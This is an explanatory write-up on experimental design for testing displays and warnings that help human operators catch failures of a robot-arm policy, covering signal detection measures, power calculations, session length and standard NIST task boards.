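A missed failure is a failing run in which the participant doesn't intervene between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. In the carrot task, the harm might be the gripper hitting the rim of the pot. If a failing run causes no harm, the end of the run can be used as the second moment. Two people who don't know which group each participant was in should mark both moments in every failing run.

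An unnecessary intervention is one that stops a run that would have succeeded. Testers can identify these interventions when operators watch recordings, because the recording shows what the policy did next. When an operator stops a live robot, nobody knows whether the policy would have recovered. Interventions made before the first sign of trouble in a failing run need their own category, so that lucky guesses aren't counted as detected failures.

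Averaging the time left before harm over only the failures that people catch can make a worse interface look better. Suppose people using one interface catch nine failures out of ten with two seconds to spare, while people using another catch only the five easiest, with three seconds to spare. The second interface has the higher average if misses are left out, but counting each miss as zero seconds gives the first an average of 1.8 seconds and the second 1.5.

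Measuring success after a takeover requires a simulator, or a real arm and objects that someone puts back in position, because a recording can't respond to what the operator does. The team should then restart the policy from the same moment without help to see whether it would have recovered. Jiang, Paris and colleagues compared the two conditions from 40 simulated robot states. The robot explored 7.7 m² more after human help than alone, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 9.0.

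The team measures awareness of the surroundings by adding events that are not marked on either display, such as a hand reaching for the pot, and asking about them with Endsley's freeze technique. Participants will know to watch for hands after the first such question, so it should come late in the session.

### Seeing more failures or just stopping more often

An operator who stops every run misses no failures, so fewer misses alone don't show that an interface helps. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity (how well operators tell failing runs from good ones) from response bias (how readily they intervene).

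The theory assumes that each run gives the operator an impression of how wrong things look, and that the operator intervenes when the impression passes a personal threshold. If *H* is the share of failures they catch and *F* is the share of good runs they stop, the formulas in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*) for sensitivity, and

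*c* = −[Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)] / 2 for bias.

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. A *d*′ of zero means the operator can't tell the runs apart. A negative *c* means the operator leans towards intervening, and a positive *c* means the operator leans towards letting the robot continue.

Both warnings in this invented example halve the misses:

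| | Failures caught | Good runs stopped | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Warning A | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| Warning B | 85% | 22% | 1.81 | −0.13 |

Warning A helps people recognise failures, while Warning B only makes them quicker to intervene. With Warning B, they make 42 unnecessary stops over 190 good runs instead of 19. Telling people to be more careful could have had the same effect. In the experiment by Rosen and colleagues, *d*′, which measures how well people distinguish collisions from non-collisions, was 1.79 with the headset, 0.94 with the monitor and 0.82 with no display, so the headset users weren't just reporting collisions more often.

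Stopping more often can still be the right choice if misses are expensive. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common failures are and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. If correct decisions cost nothing, the operator should intervene when what they see is at least β times as likely in a failing run as in a good one, where

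β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of an unnecessary stop / cost of a miss)

and *p* is the share of runs that fail.

The test therefore needs a realistic failure rate. For example, an operator might have a *d*′ of 1.81 and consider missing a failure and stopping a good run equally bad. If half the runs fail, an operator using the best threshold catches 82% of failures and stops 18% of good runs. If 5% fail, the operator catches only 24% of failures and stops fewer than 1% of good runs. The same person with the same display would catch over three times the share of failures just because failures were more common.

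Participants also need to know how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary stop. If a miss is ten times as bad and 5% of runs fail, this operator should catch about 71% of failures and stop 10% of good runs, which is close to the first row of the table. The team could deduct ten points for a miss and one for an unnecessary stop, and pay participants by their score.

According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best strategy for an operator with a warning system uses two thresholds, so that the operator intervenes more readily after an alarm and less readily without one. The team should therefore score runs with and without an alarm separately, which would also show whether people rely too much on the monitor when it gives no alarm. This question needs more data than the others because, at ReAP's miss rate with π₀, each participant would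 see only one or two failures without an alarm. With 23 people per group, the share of these failures that participants miss would have to rise from 30% to over 60% for the experiment to reliably detect the increase.

The formulas don't work for anyone who catches every failure, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. This will happen often, since a person who catches 85% of failures on average has a 20% chance of catching all ten. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one remedy, which is to add 0.5 to both the number of catches and the number of unnecessary stops, and 1 to both the number of failing runs and the number of good runs. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

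They also warn that *d*′ is independent of bias only if impressions of failing and good runs are normally distributed with equal variance. That is doubtful here because some failures are obvious and others nearly invisible, so any report should include the plain percentages as well.

### How many people

Suppose people miss 30% of failures without the warning, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15% at the 5% significance level. If every judgement were independent, the number of failing runs per condition would be

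*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Ten judgements by one person are not independent, because an inattentive participant will miss several failures. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a correction for students who learn in the same group, and it works equally well for failures that the same person watches. The team multiplies *n* by

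1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of failures per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. With ten failures and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The team then needs about 224 judgements, or 23 people per condition and 92 in total.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. In educational studies, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. The differences between participants in Qu and colleagues' Duke experiment imply a correlation of about 0.06, but those participants answered questions about a walking robot, and the ability to catch a robot arm's failures may vary more from person to person. A correlation of 0.06 would require 19 people per condition and 0.20 would require 33, so a cautious team would recruit 33.

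The recorded failures are also only a sample of what can go wrong. If everyone watches the same ten and three of them suit the overlay, the result may not hold for other failures. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments of this kind, for example 40 people and 40 stimuli. Missed failures are a different measure, so the number doesn't apply directly, but drawing each person's ten failures from a pool of 40 would make the result less dependent on a few recordings. No simple formula gives the statistical power when both people and recordings vary, but Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, explain how to estimate it by simulating the experiment many times and counting how often it detects the effect.

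Testing whether the warning works better on one display than on the other is much harder. Suppose the warning cuts misses from 30% to 15% on the screen and from 30% to 7.5% with the overlay. Detecting this difference would take about 164 people per condition, or 656 in total. A team with 92 participants can measure the warning's effect, but if it detects no difference in that effect between the displays, it shouldn't conclude that there is none.

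Small experiments often fail to give clear support for a hypothesis. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) calculated that its experiments, with 25 participants, would clearly support one of its hypotheses only 41% of the time.

### Rare failures and long sessions

A realistic failure rate makes the sessions long. The table uses an assumed failure rate of 5%, a run length of 30 seconds and a correlation of 0.1.

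| Failures per person | Runs per person | Watching time | People per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 20 minutes | 65 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 minutes | 33 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 minutes | 23 |
| 20 | 400 | 200 minutes | 18 |

Short sessions require the least total watching time, at 22 hours per condition with two failures per session, compared with 38 hours with ten. But a 20-minute session would miss much of the decline in attention that makes supervision difficult. Fifty-minute sessions with 33 people look like the best compromise. If participants are hard to find, fewer people could each do two such sessions on different days.

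For a policy that fails in 1% of runs, showing each participant ten failures would take more than eight hours. Researchers could insert extra failures, but participants would then intervene more readily and have less time to get bored. It is probably better to test with a policy that naturally fails in 5% of runs and to be careful about applying the results to a more reliable one.

Comparing the start and end of each session shows how operators' performance changes. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their bias changes and not because their sensitivity (their ability to recognise faults) falls. If robot supervisors behave the same way, reminding them of the consequences of a miss might help, but if their sensitivity falls, they probably need a break.

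### Recorded runs, live robots and trained operators

Recordings show every participant the same failures, but participants know that a recorded arm can't hit them or break anything. Flat video also hides depth, which could bias the test in favour of an overlay. Replaying the recorded motions on a real arm solves the depth problem, but a carrot that slipped out of the gripper in the recording may stay in it during the replay.

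Researchers can sensibly start with recordings and then test the most promising interface live. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) describes this approach for studies of how people perceive a robot's social behaviour. Its video results suggested that a live study would need 22 participants to compare a robot that used body language and speech with one that used neither, but 6,902 to compare body language with speech. The researchers could therefore see, before using a real robot, that the second comparison needed a different design.

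In the live test, participants could press a button when they would intervene, and the policy could continue whenever that was safe. The team would then know which interventions were unnecessary, but the task would be less realistic.

Students are easy to recruit, but they don't know how the policy usually fails or when it recovers. At a minimum, they should watch many ordinary runs before the test, including some in which the policy corrects itself. Even then, they can't replace someone who has worked with the robot for a year. Jiang, Paris and colleagues leave testing with experienced operators to future work.

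Few laboratories can find 92 trained operators, but they could have each operator use all four versions of the interface. Differences between people would then largely cancel out, and about 11 operators would be enough if the interfaces affected them all similarly. Using 12 would let each version come first equally often. Each operator would watch for nearly seven hours, spread over several days, and habits from one version might carry over to the next.

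### Standard task boards

Test objects such as carrots and pots differ between laboratories, which makes results hard to compare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes designs for boards on which robots carry out assembly tasks such as inserting parts and threading belts. Anyone can download models of the first board's parts or buy the board from the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Many failures are also easy to score on a board, because a peg is either in its hole or not.

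Kamran, Marvel and colleagues describe an adapted version of the board in *Metrics for Evaluation of Mixed Reality Technologies for Robotic Assembly*. It has nine tasks, including bars, rods, gears, a nut and a USB connector. When the researchers tried the tasks with a pendant, all nine first attempts failed and four of the nine second attempts succeeded, so the board is hard enough. Each task took them between two and six minutes. A policy that took as long would have to fail much more than 5% of the time for a session to contain enough failures.

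A supervision test also needs different rules from NIST's test protocol, which voids a trial if a human interferes in any way, including remotely, because it is meant to measure the robot alone. A supervision test could score the robot up to the intervention and the operator from then on. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) offer metrics for robots that estimate their own ability before, during or after a task. These metrics could help a team extend the test to warnings given before the arm moves.

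Placing the large gear would be a good first task. In the pendant trials, a raised part of the gear hid the hole from the person steering. If a policy released the gear slightly out of line, an operator might think it was in place, and the team could test whether either display helped the operator notice the error.
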